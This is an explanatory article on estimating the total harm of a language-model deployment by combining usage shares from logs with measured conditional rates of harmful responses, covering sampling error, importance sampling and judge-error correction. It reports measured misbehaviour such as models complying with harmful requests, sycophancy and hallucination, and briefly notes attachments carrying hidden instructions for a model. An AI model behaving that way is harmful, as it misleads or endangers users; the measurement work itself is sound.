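# Estimating the total harm of an AI deployment from what users do and how the model responds

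## What is being estimated, and the formula

The total harm of an AI deployment is the damage a model's responses do, over a day or a year, across everyone who uses it. For a language model, that total depends on how often people bring it each kind of request or conversation and how often it responds harmfully to each kind. A developer or an outside auditor can measure the two separately and combine them. Software engineers have estimated failure rates this way for decades, and OpenAI now publishes partial estimates of this kind for its models.

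### Why a benchmark score does not give the answer

Most published safety figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Benchmark scores can be used to rank models, but they don't measure how often each prompt, or one like it, comes up in real use. We need that frequency to estimate the amount of harm.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains both kinds of figure for harassment. On a benchmark of conversations that OpenAI had picked because its earlier models handled them badly, GPT-5.5 followed the harassment policy 82.2% of the time and broke it in the other 17.8% of cases. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would count as potential violations. Multiplying the benchmark rate by the traffic would forecast 178,000 violations per million turns,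 roughly 320 times the 560 given by the representative rate.

OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for a newer model. The estimate of 560 is also uncertain. OpenAI calls the method behind it experimental, acknowledges that its biases are sometimes significant, and leaves out the other safeguards that stop some bad responses in the live product. The estimate is still more useful than a precise error rate on the difficult set, because it measures the right quantity.

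Difficult prompts are useful for debug testing, where testers look for failures so that someone can fix them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes this from acceptance testing, where testers treat the system as if it were already in service and check whether it fails rarely enough. Zhao illustrates the difference with Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running, on average. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A tester who only counts faults would therefore wrongly conclude that removing the 100 rare faults was more valuable.

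The mix of use matters just as much for language models. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. According to Zhao, it scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. The same model would therefore be right about 87% of the time for a user who asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one, but about 59% of the time if that ratio were reversed.

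### The terms

A *context* is everything the model receives before it responds: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any earlier turns of the conversation, and the latest user message.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same context can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The *output distribution* is the probability of each response a model may give to one fixed context. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) criticises safety testers for mostly searching for inputs that draw out bad behaviour and then sampling only one or a few responses to each.

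The *conditional rate* is the probability that the model shows a given behaviour in a given context or class of contexts. To get it from the output distribution, add up the probabilities of all the responses that count as harmful:

r(c) = Σ p(x | c) × h(x, c), summed over all possible responses x

Here p(x | c) is the probability of response x in context c, and h(x, c) is 1 if a judge labels the response harmful and 0 if not. The *judge* is a classifier, usually another language model. Angell and colleagues call this quantity the query risk.

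The *activity distribution* is the share of a deployment's use that falls on each kind of request or conversation. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) cites Musa's 1993 work for this concept.

*Prevalence* is the share of all responses in a deployment that show the behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI try to forecast it for each type of misbehaviour before a model is released. In the harassment case above, the 0.056% is a prevalence, while the 17.8% is a conditional rate for a class of contexts that OpenAI selected for being hard.

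### The formula

For ordinary software the calculation is short. A fixed program gives the same response to the same input, so each input either fails or it doesn't, and the probability that the next use fails is simply the combined share of use that falls on the failing inputs. Zhao gives this as the starting point for language models too. The change they force is that an input no longer passes or fails outright, so the conditional rate takes the place of the yes-or-no verdict. Multiply by the number of uses, attach to each kind of harmful output a severity weight (a number stating how bad one instance is relative to others), and the result is:

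**expected harm = number of uses × sum over contexts of (share of use × conditional rate × severity weight)**

In symbols, H = N × Σ a(c) × r(c) × s(c). If every severity weight s(c) is 1, the formula gives the expected number of harmful responses. If N is also removed, it gives their prevalence. Anyone who quotes a result should say which of these quantities it is, because expected severity and failure probability can move in opposite directions when a model changes.

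Zhao separates reliability from safety, because a service can fail constantly without hurting anyone, and says that safety claims need their own hazard analysis. That distinction is fair, so an estimate of harm can use the engineers' arithmetic but needs a different definition of failure.

Exact contexts almost never recur, so assessors cannot sum over them one at a time and instead group them into classes. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which applies the method to systems of several cooperating models, divides inputs into non-overlapping classes of similar difficulty. The conditional rate of a class is the average over its contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. A coarse class can hide large differences between contexts. An average failure rate of 0.001 could come from a rate of 0.001 in every conversation, or from 0.0001 in 99% of conversations and 0.09 in the rest. The total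 is the same either way, provided that the test sample mirrors real use within the class as well as between classes.

A "use" can be a message, a whole conversation or a finished task, but the shares and the rates must refer to the same unit. One harmful response per 10,000 messages is about one per 1,000 conversations if conversations run to ten messages and the harmful responses fall in different conversations.

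The formula holds for any deployment. But filling it in with shares from last month's logs and rates from next month's model assumes that users' behavior does not depend on the model's behavior (the independence assumption).

### A worked example

Suppose that a service handles 1,000,000 messages a day, and set all the severity weights to 1.

| Kind of use | Share of use | Messages a day | Conditional rate | Harmful outputs a day |
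|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 500,000 | 0.00001 | 5 |
| Advice | 45% | 450,000 | 0.0001 | 45 |
| Emotional support | 4.9% | 49,000 | 0.001 | 49 |
| Harmful requests | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000,000 | | 109 |

The prevalence is 109 in a million, or about one message in 9,200. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts from each class would give the plain average of the four rates, about 0.0028. Multiplying that by the traffic would give about 2,778 harmful outputs a day, which is 25 times too many. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests would lead to an estimate of 10,000.

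Look also at where the 109 come from. The model fails on harmful requests at ten times the rate of any other class, and they contribute 10 of the 109, because hardly anyone sends them. Advice and emotional support contribute 94. (A severity weight of ten on the harmful requests would put them on top again.)

If the same model runs in a companionship app, where 60% of the messages are emotional support, 34.9% advice, 5% coding and 0.1% harmful requests, the expected count rises to about 645 a day. The question "how harmful is this model?" therefore has a definite answer only for a particular deployment.

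### Expected count and the probability of at least one

With 109 harmful outputs expected every day, there will almost certainly be at least one tomorrow. For rarer behaviours, it is uncertain whether any will occur, and the expected count does not answer that question.

Take 1,000,000 queries a day and a rate of one in a million. The expected count is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. The probability of at least one event is 1 minus the probability that every single query passes:

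1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

No events occur on about 37% of days, one occurs on another 37%, and two or more occur on the remaining 26%, which brings the average up to one per day.

In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the two quantities as equal. They write the expression for the probability of at least one event, with exactly these numbers, and give its value as approximately 1. The two quantities are close only when the expected count is small. At an expected count of 0.01 the probability is just under 1%, and at 0.1 it is 9.5%. At 1 the probability is 63%, but treating the two as equal gives 100%. The error doesn't affect their method, and their statement in the same footnote that such a model would *on average* produce at least one harmful output a day is correct.

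The 63% probability is also right only if queries fail independently of one another. The expected count doesn't need this assumption, because expected counts add up even when failures come in clusters. If a fault in the service appears on one day in a hundred and then causes 100 harmful responses, the average is still one a day, but 99% of days have none. Zhao lists several ways in which real requests become linked like this, including shared caches and shared retrieved documents.

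Which figure to use depends on the harm. For common, minor harms, the useful figure is the count. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. For such a behaviour, the useful figure is the probability that it occurs at all over a stated period, because a second occurrence hardly matters. A risk that seems tolerable over a day may not be tolerable over a year. For example, an expected count of 0.01 a day comes to 3.65 over a year, which makes the probability of at least one event about 97%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include the period in their definition of reliability, which is the probability of completing a specified number of future tasks without a failure.

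### Who needs the estimate, and for what

Developers first need this estimate when they decide whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues forecast the prevalence of behaviours before release to inform that decision, then measure the same behaviours in live traffic to see how far off the forecasts were. Zhao sketches a possible release rule for a customer-support service, which would accept the new version only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure per billing-dispute conversation is below a hypothetical threshold of 2.5%. The rule is useful because it specifies the users, the unit, the severity and the strength of evidence, none of which a benchmark score provides by itself.

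The activity distribution should matter most when comparing models, because it can change which one looks safer. Suppose a rival to the model in the worked example halves the rate of harmful outputs on harmful requests, to 0.005, and doubles the rate on advice, to 0.0002. Its unweighted average over the four classes is 44% lower, so it scores better on the benchmark, but in the deployment it produces 149 harmful outputs a day against the original model's 109. The conditional rates can also mislead if testers sample too few responses. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, found that models with comparable scores on a shallow test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. Multiplying that difference by the query volume gives the difference in expected incidents.

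A business may want the comparison in money. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deployment decisions, calculates an expected cost per request in which the operator pays for computation every time and for failures only when they happen. It does not let savings on computation offset severe harm, which it treats as "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". This seems right, because an expected-harm total without such a limit would allow any disaster whose probability is low enough, which the people who set the severity weights may not have intended.

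The same breakdown shows where to spend on safeguards. In the worked example, a filter that halves the rate on harmful requests prevents 5 harmful outputs a day, while training that halves the rate on emotional support prevents about 24. If the two cost the same and the harms are equally bad, the training is the better choice, although the conditional rates alone would favor the filter.

Outside auditors and customers can also use the formula, but they often need only part of the sum. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a vendor may care about every domain, a programmer about coding, and a Python developer about Python alone. A company that buys the example model only for coding can ignore three of the four rows and should expect about one harmful output per 100,000 messages.

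## Measuring what users do

An assessor can measure conditional rates in a laboratory, but the activity distribution can only come from people using a model. To measure it, the assessor has to choose a data source, a unit to count, a set of classes and a time period. Some of these choices can change the final estimate by a factor of two or three.

### Where the data come from

A developer's logs are the best source because they contain the full contexts that real users produced. Williams and colleagues uniformly sampled eligible user messages from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. In a sample like this, each use, such as coding, appears about as often as it does in the traffic, so its share doesn't have to be estimated separately. But outsiders cannot get these logs, and privacy limits what the developer's own staff may read.

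Developers can publish usage shares without publishing the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyzes one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Software removed personal information, and a language model then assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages for context because a message like "10 more" is meaningless on its own. No researcher read any of these messages. To check the labels, the team compared the model's choices with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Outsiders can also use WildChat as a substitute for private logs. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series with messages up to September 2026.

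Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes a similar series called the Economic Index, which sorts conversations by work task. For the March 2026 edition, according to PPC Land, Anthropic sampled a million conversations from one week in February. They came from the Claude.ai chat service and Anthropic's API, which other software uses to call the model. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled at a higher rate, enough to show hourly usage, and reported conversations in its own products separately from API traffic.

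Surveys are a poor way to measure what share of use goes to each purpose, because people misreport what they do. Counting what people write about online is no better. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Zao-Sanders, who collected posts from sites such as Reddit and Quora and ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. In their own sample, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. People with a story to tell are presumably more likely to post about their chatbot. Surveys are more useful for learning what happens after the conversation ends, which logs don't record, and Anthropic added a survey in April 2026 partly for that reason.

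Some of the published shares are directly relevant to harm. The main mental health figures are estimates that OpenAI published alongside an update to GPT-5, and The Decoder reported further figures from the same work. It also reported the share of coding in Anthropic's February sample.

| Activity | Share | Counted over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programming | 4.2% | ChatGPT messages | Chatterji and colleagues |
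| Coding | 35% | Claude conversations | The Decoder |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | ChatGPT messages | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | ChatGPT messages | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | ChatGPT messages | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Weekly ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| Signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm | 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users | The Decoder |
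| Signs of emotional dependence | 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users | The Decoder |

OpenAI calls its mental-health figures rough and warns that the categories overlap, so the figures can't simply be added. One company's usage shares can also be far off for another's product. An auditor who used Anthropic's coding figure for ChatGPT would overstate coding about eightfold. Chatterji and colleagues noticed a similar gap with an earlier Anthropic study and attributed it partly to different users and partly to Anthropic having counted only conversations that might relate to work.

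### Messages, conversations or users

The same data give different shares depending on whether we count conversations or messages. Suppose a service has 99 conversations about recipes with two user messages each, and one role-play conversation with 50. Role play is 1% of the conversations but 50 of the 248 messages, or about 20%. Chatterji and colleagues took one message per conversation, so if role-play conversations run longer than average, their 0.4% understates role play's share of messages. OpenAI later switched to sampling messages uniformly and acknowledged in its *Download data and methodology* that the change moved some of the reported shares.

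A sample of messages has its own slant, because people who write more appear in it more often. Whether that matters depends on the question. Take a service with 1,000 users:

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 900 | 100 |
| Messages each per week | 10 | 90 |
| Total messages per week | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of their messages seeking emotional support | 2% | 20% |

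A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 500 from light users and 500 from heavy users, although heavy users are only a tenth of the people. About 10 of the light users' messages (2%) and 100 of the heavy users' (20%) would seek emotional support, or 11% of the sample. The average user's share is 3.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%).

Almquist, Arya and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Sampling of Users from (Online) Activity Data*, worked out how to estimate figures for users from a sample of activity. When the sample is a small part of all activity, a user's chance of appearing in it is roughly proportional to how active that user is. They corrected for this by weighting each observation by the inverse of the user's activity, and applied the method to 888,093 workouts from Strava, an app on which athletes log runs and rides.

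In the example, each message from a light user gets a weight of 1/10 and each message from a heavy user 1/90. The total weight of the sample is then 500/10 + 500/90 = 55.6, and that of the messages seeking emotional support is 10/10 + 100/90 = 2.11. Dividing 2.11 by 55.6 gives the expected 3.8%. An assessor who has sampled users instead can weight each user by their activity to recover the 11%.

The 11% is the right figure for estimating the number of harmful responses, because heavy users receive more responses and should count for more. With the conditional rate of 0.001 from the earlier worked example, the 18,000 weekly messages would produce about 2 harmful responses in emotional-support conversations. Using 3.8% would give 0.7, about a third as many. The user-level figure describes a typical user's habits. Outsiders usually cannot compute it from published data, because OpenAI separates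 messages from accounts before classifying them.

OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania use another measure, the share of users who show possible signs at least once in a week. That is why 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages can both be right. In July 2025, about 700 million people sent 18 billion messages a week, according to Chatterji and colleagues. At those volumes, the two percentages correspond to 490,000 people and 1.8 million messages, or between three and four such messages per person. Multiplying the 0.07% by the number of messages would overestimate the total sevenfold. The user figure also grows with the length of the period, since more people show possible signs at least once in a year than in any given week, while the message figure need not grow.

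For some harms, the conversation is a better unit of measurement than the message. In describing its work on self-harm and harm to others, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. A classifier that reads only the last ten messages will miss a sign that appeared thirty messages earlier.

### How fine the classes must be

Coarse classes are a problem when someone reuses the conditional rates for a different mix of use, such as next year's traffic or another company's app. Reuse works only if the rate is roughly constant within each class. Otherwise, a shift in use within a class can change the harm without changing any class's share of use.

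The 24 topics in the ChatGPT study are too coarse for measuring misuse. OpenAI built them to understand how people use its product, and none is specific to misuse. A request for help building a weapon would probably be classified as how-to advice, which makes up 8.5% of messages and also includes requests for help fixing a bicycle.

Suppose that one how-to message in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, and that the model responds harmfully to 1% of those and to 0.001% of the rest. The conditional rate for the class is then about 0.00002. If dangerous requests double to two in 1,000, the rate rises by half, to 0.00003, but how-to advice can still make up 8.5% of messages, so an assessor who tracked only topic shares would miss the increase.

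More classes help only if they separate uses with different rates of harm. Anthropic found over 3,000 distinct work tasks on Claude.ai, but a task such as looking for weaknesses in a network covers both the company's security staff and an attacker. A practical check is to split a class by something that might matter, such as the user's apparent purpose, the length of the conversation or the language, and measure the rate of harm in each part. The split is worth keeping if the rates differ enough that a plausible shift in use would change the total.

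Small classes are hard to measure, which limits how finely use can be split. OpenAI samples 100,000 conversations a month for its published series. A class that makes up 0.01% of conversations would appear about ten times in that sample, and the count would typically vary by three in either direction by chance. OpenAI also adds random noise to the published figures to protect privacy, which makes the figures for small classes even less reliable.

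Classifier errors are a bigger problem. If the classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000, then among 100,000 messages it will flag about 100 ordinary ones along with the ten real cases, and the class will look eleven times larger than it is. People can correct for this by reading a sample of the flagged messages and counting how many belong to the class. Finding any cases the classifier missed is much harder, because they are scattered among the 99,890 messages it didn't flag.

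### What the logs leave out

Even a developer's own logs cover only part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats (ChatGPT conversations kept out of the user's normal history), employee traffic, and everything from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). They also left out users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models and, for technical reasons, all conversations with file attachments. They say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

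Each of these exclusions could hide particular harms:

- People who want to keep a conversation private may choose a Temporary Chat or refuse the use of their data. Some of them are planning a crime, and many more are probably discussing an illness, an affair or a client's secrets.
- Businesses use Enterprise accounts and the API to screen job applicants, answer customers and process claims, where one recurring error can affect thousands of people who never see the model. The API also carries companionship apps, whose operators write their own system prompts, as well as any automated spam or fraud.
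- A coding agent can delete files or leak passwords, which a chatbot without tools cannot do.
- Attachments include medical scans, contracts, photographs of other people, and documents in which someone has hidden instructions for the model.

Williams and colleagues studied Codex separately, using roughly 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. Those sessions are informative about harm inside the company but are weaker evidence about customers, who may be less skilled and may give the agent access to very different systems.

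Chatterji and colleagues excluded some of the same groups, as well as users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. Leaving out banned accounts is a serious problem for an estimate of misuse, since misuse is one of the main reasons for a ban, though it hardly matters for a study of the economics of ChatGPT. Leaving out minors removes the users whom some conversations would harm most.

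The size of the error depends on how much traffic is missing from the logs and how much more or less common harmful requests are in it. If the logs leave out a fraction e of the traffic, and harmful requests are k times as common there as in the rest, the true share of harmful requests is (1 − e) + e × k times the measured one. With a fifth of the traffic missing and harmful requests ten times as common in it, the factor is 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. If the missing fifth is office work with no harmful requests, the factor is 0.8, and the logs overstate the share.

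A developer can count the messages it leaves out without reading them, so it should know e and only has to guess k. It can then report a range. It is easy to make the mistake of combining the number of uses in all traffic with shares from only the messages left after filtering, which assumes that k is 1. Chatterji and colleagues do this when they split the total count of consumer messages into work and non-work. The assumption probably causes little error there, but it would be a bad one for harmful requests.

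No change to the filters will recover requests that users have learned not to make, because those never reach the logs.

### The time window

A long sampling window smooths out seasonal changes and one-off events, and it contains more examples of rare activities. A short, recent window is closer to the traffic the next model will receive. Williams and colleagues sampled about 14 weeks of traffic for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.4. They had favoured longer windows for forecasting but later concluded that the most recent data might have worked better.

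Usage changes fast enough to make estimates outdated. Chatterji and colleagues found that between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. New features can change these shares abruptly. Multimedia use spiked in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image tools, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports another rise, to 7.8% of messages, after an image release in April 2026. An estimate based on the previous month's logs would have given too little weight to harmful images.

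A falling share can also mean that an activity has moved elsewhere. Technical help dropped from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages that same year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents. Anthropic (2026) also describes coding moving from Claude.ai to its API. Someone who tracked only chat logs would conclude that the risk from coding was shrinking, when it may have been growing in traffic that the logs exclude.

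Williams and colleagues compared how much the rate of each category of misbehaviour varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed from one model to the next. The week-to-week variation was larger for the median category, but the change between models was larger for the categories that varied most (above the 75th percentile). Last month's traffic may therefore be a poor guide to the rate of a typical misbehaviour even if the model stays the same, though the largest jumps still tend to come with a new model.

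Users do not account for all of the week-to-week variation. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other changes while the models were in use, and Williams and colleagues warn that this confounds the comparison. Chance must also play a part. Their sample for GPT-5.2 had about 200,000 conversations over seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. At the rate they measured for unsafe responses about self-harm, 5 per 100,000, an average week would have one or two cases, so the weekly rate could double or drop to zero with no change in anyone's behaviour.

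A cleaner test would run the same model and system prompt on conversations from each week, with samples large enough to keep random variation small. Any remaining variation between weeks would come from changes in what users sent.

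## Measuring how often the model misbehaves in a given context

To measure a conditional rate, an assessor gives the model a context, collects responses and counts how many a judge labels harmful. In a large deployment, a rate of one in 10,000 can matter, but harmful responses that rare seldom appear in a small sample. A judge that correctly labels 99.9% of harmless responses can also produce more false alarms than real cases.

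### Why one response per prompt is not enough

Angell and colleagues measured how much misbehavior goes undetected when a model is tested with only one response per request. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and gave them to five small models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. They added no jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training). They first collected one greedy response to each request, with the model picking the most likely next word at every step. They then collected 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, a setting at which the model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities.

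| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

As the number of samples per request increased, the number of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response rose from 5 to about 232. The model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

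These percentages are shares of requests, but the formula for expected harm requires rates of harmful responses. With 10,000 samples per request, a model that responds harmfully to each of the 313 requests once in 2,000 tries would score about 99%. A model that always responds harmfully to 5 of the requests and never to the rest would score 1.6%, but it would produce 32 times as many harmful responses if users sent all the requests equally often. The right-hand column shows that single responses miss a lot of rare behaviour, but it can't be used to compare the total harm of two models.

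Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled four small models 20 times each on 876 harmful prompts, varying the temperature and the random seed. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label of a single response matched the label based on all the samples 92.5% of the time.

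That level of agreement may be good enough for deciding whether a model usually refuses, but not for estimating a low rate of harmful responses. If a prompt produces a harmful response once in 1,000 tries, even a sample of twenty responses will usually contain only refusals.

In Larsen's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, 5.1% of prompts changed label between seeds at temperature 0, compared with 23.6% at temperature 1. An assessor should therefore use the same temperature and system prompt as the live product.

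### The error of repeated sampling

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to collect k responses to one context and divide the number of harmful ones by k. If the true rate is r, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its error from chance) is:

√(r × (1 − r) / k)

Dividing the standard error by r gives the relative error. For a rare behaviour this is close to 1/√(k × r), where k × r is the expected number of harmful responses. The precision therefore depends on how many harmful responses the assessor finds. With a hundred, the relative error is about 10%, and with ten it is about 32%.

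If a model responds harmfully at a rate of 0.0001, an assessor needs about a million responses to find a hundred harmful ones. A sample of 10,000 would contain one on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. If an assessor finds ten harmful responses in 10,000, the estimated rate is 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Collecting a million responses to each of the 313 requests would mean generating and judging 313 million responses for every model.

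### Many wordings of the same request

A precise rate for one wording of a request may be badly wrong for another. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make the requests more effective. The estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording.

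The worst of 25 rewordings overstates the effect of a typical one, and some of these rates are indirect estimates. But Angell and colleagues confirmed the effect by directly sampling 100 responses to each version of 100 of the requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst rewording.

This matters for the rate of a whole class. Suppose that 4% of the wordings users choose have a rate of 19%, and the rest have a rate of practically zero. The class rate is 0.04 × 0.19 = 0.0076. An assessor who can afford 10,000 responses might spend them in either of these ways:

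| Wordings tested | Responses to each | Relative error of the class rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 155% |
| 10,000 | 1 | about 11% |

With ten wordings, there is a 66% chance that none of them is a dangerous one, and the estimate is then close to zero however many responses the assessor collects. In general, with K wordings and m responses to each, the variance of the estimate is:

B/K + W/(K × m)

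B is the variance of the rate across wordings, and W is the average of r × (1 − r), which measures the randomness of the responses. If the total number of responses, K × m, is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so adding wordings always helps.

One response per prompt can therefore be enough to estimate a class average if the prompts are a large random sample of what users write. It is not enough for a benchmark of a few hundred prompts, or to estimate the rate in a single context.

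An assessor also can't assume that one model's rate applies to another. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 prompts to seven models. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, or 8.5%, but only 18 prompts drew harmful responses from all seven. Some of this variation must be chance, since each model answered each prompt only once. But chance can't explain why the overall rates ranged from 1.5% for one Qwen model to 6.2% for one Gemma model.

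Counting malicious prompts would have been an even worse substitute for measuring responses, because the prompts' sources labelled 53% of them malicious but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful.

### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, an assessor can estimate a low rate from far fewer responses. The assessor draws them from a second model (the proposal) that shows the behaviour more often than the model under test (the target), then corrects for the difference.

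As before, the rate is the sum of p(x) × h(x) over all responses, where p(x) is the target's probability of giving response x and h(x) is the judge's label. Write q(x) for the proposal's probability of giving the same response. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

r = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from the proposal. To estimate it, the assessor samples responses from the proposal, counts each harmful one as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and divides the total by the number of samples. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so the assessor can calculate p(x) and q(x) by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the response. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful response that the target can.

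Suppose the target's rate of harmful responses is 0.0001 and the proposal's is 0.1, and that every harmful response is 1,000 times as likely under the proposal. Each harmful response has a weight of 0.001. Among 500 samples we expect 50 harmful ones, which gives 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, the correct rate. The relative error is √(0.9/50), or about 13%. Plain sampling would need about 556,000 responses to reach the same error.

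This is the ideal case, because in practice the weights vary. Suppose the target's harmful responses are of two equally common kinds, and the proposal produces one kind 9.99% of the time and the other only 0.01% of the time. The rarer kind then has a weight of 0.5. About 95% of the time, a run of 500 samples contains no responses of the rarer kind, and the estimate comes out near 0.00005, half the true rate. Most of the other runs contain exactly one, which raises the estimate to about 0.00105, more than ten times the true rate. The estimates still average out to the true rate, but almost all of them are far from it. The assessor would not notice the problem, because a typical run contains about 50 harmful responses with nearly equal weights.

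A good proposal must therefore misbehave often and in the same ways as the target. Angell and colleagues use altered versions of the target and choose the one that should give the most stable estimates. For most requests, their estimates from 1,000 proposal samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 samples drawn directly from the target. They say their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough for rates of around 0.0001.

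The plain estimates stopped at 10,000 samples, so the comparison could hardly have shown a much larger saving and is a weak test of the lowest rates. At a rate of 0.0001, the plain estimate rests on about one harmful response and has a relative error of 100%. The comparison also left out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful responses. It therefore supports the method well for rates of about 0.001 and above, but it does not check far lower estimates, such as the five in a trillion that Angell and colleagues give for Phi-4 on one request.

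The method also worked for behaviours other than compliance with harmful requests. Angell and colleagues tested two models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), using 20 leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest where the fault was rarest.

The proposal, as Angell and colleagues build it, requires access to the target's internal parameters, which outside auditors of a commercial model usually don't have. They tested only single messages, on small models that don't reason before answering. They explain how to extend the method to conversations, but a simulated user would have to write the later messages, and the weights from all the turns would multiply together. If the weight typically varied by a factor of three at each turn, the product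 could vary by a factor of nearly 60,000 over ten turns. They also use their estimates to forecast the worst rates among requests they haven't tested.

The most important gap for estimating total harm is ordinary use, which accounted for 99 of the 109 harmful outputs a day in the earlier worked example. Angell and colleagues had to choose prompts that would draw out bad behaviour fairly often so that they could check their results against plain sampling. They write that modelling the ordinary prompts people send, and estimating rates for those, would be "an extremely valuable extension".

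### Correcting for the judge's errors

The judge misses some harmful responses and flags some harmless ones, although we have treated its labels as correct so far. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses it flags.

False positives inflate the estimate of a low misbehaviour rate, just as they inflate the estimated size of a small class of messages. If the true rate is 0.0001, a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about 1,090 of a million responses, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a raw flag rate overstates how often rare behaviours occur and understates how often common ones do. For this judge, the crossover is at a true rate of about 1%.

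If we know both error rates, we can undo the bias. The flag rate is made up of true and false flags:

flag rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × false-positive rate

Solving for r gives:

**r = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)**

Lee and colleagues credit this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In the example, it gives (0.00109 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0001, the correct value.

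For rare behaviours, the difficulty is the false-positive rate. The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a slight error in either can swamp it:

| False-positive rate the assessor assumes | Corrected number of harmful responses per million |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 211 |
| 0.10% | 100 |
| 0.11% | −11 |

A rate can't be negative, so assessors usually replace a negative result with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to comparisons of scientific reviews, does this whenever the flag rate falls below the false-positive rate. Such a zero means only that the judge can't separate the behaviour from its own false alarms. The paper also reports the uncertainty by recalculating the estimate 10,000 times with error rates redrawn at random to reflect the small number of human labels behind them.

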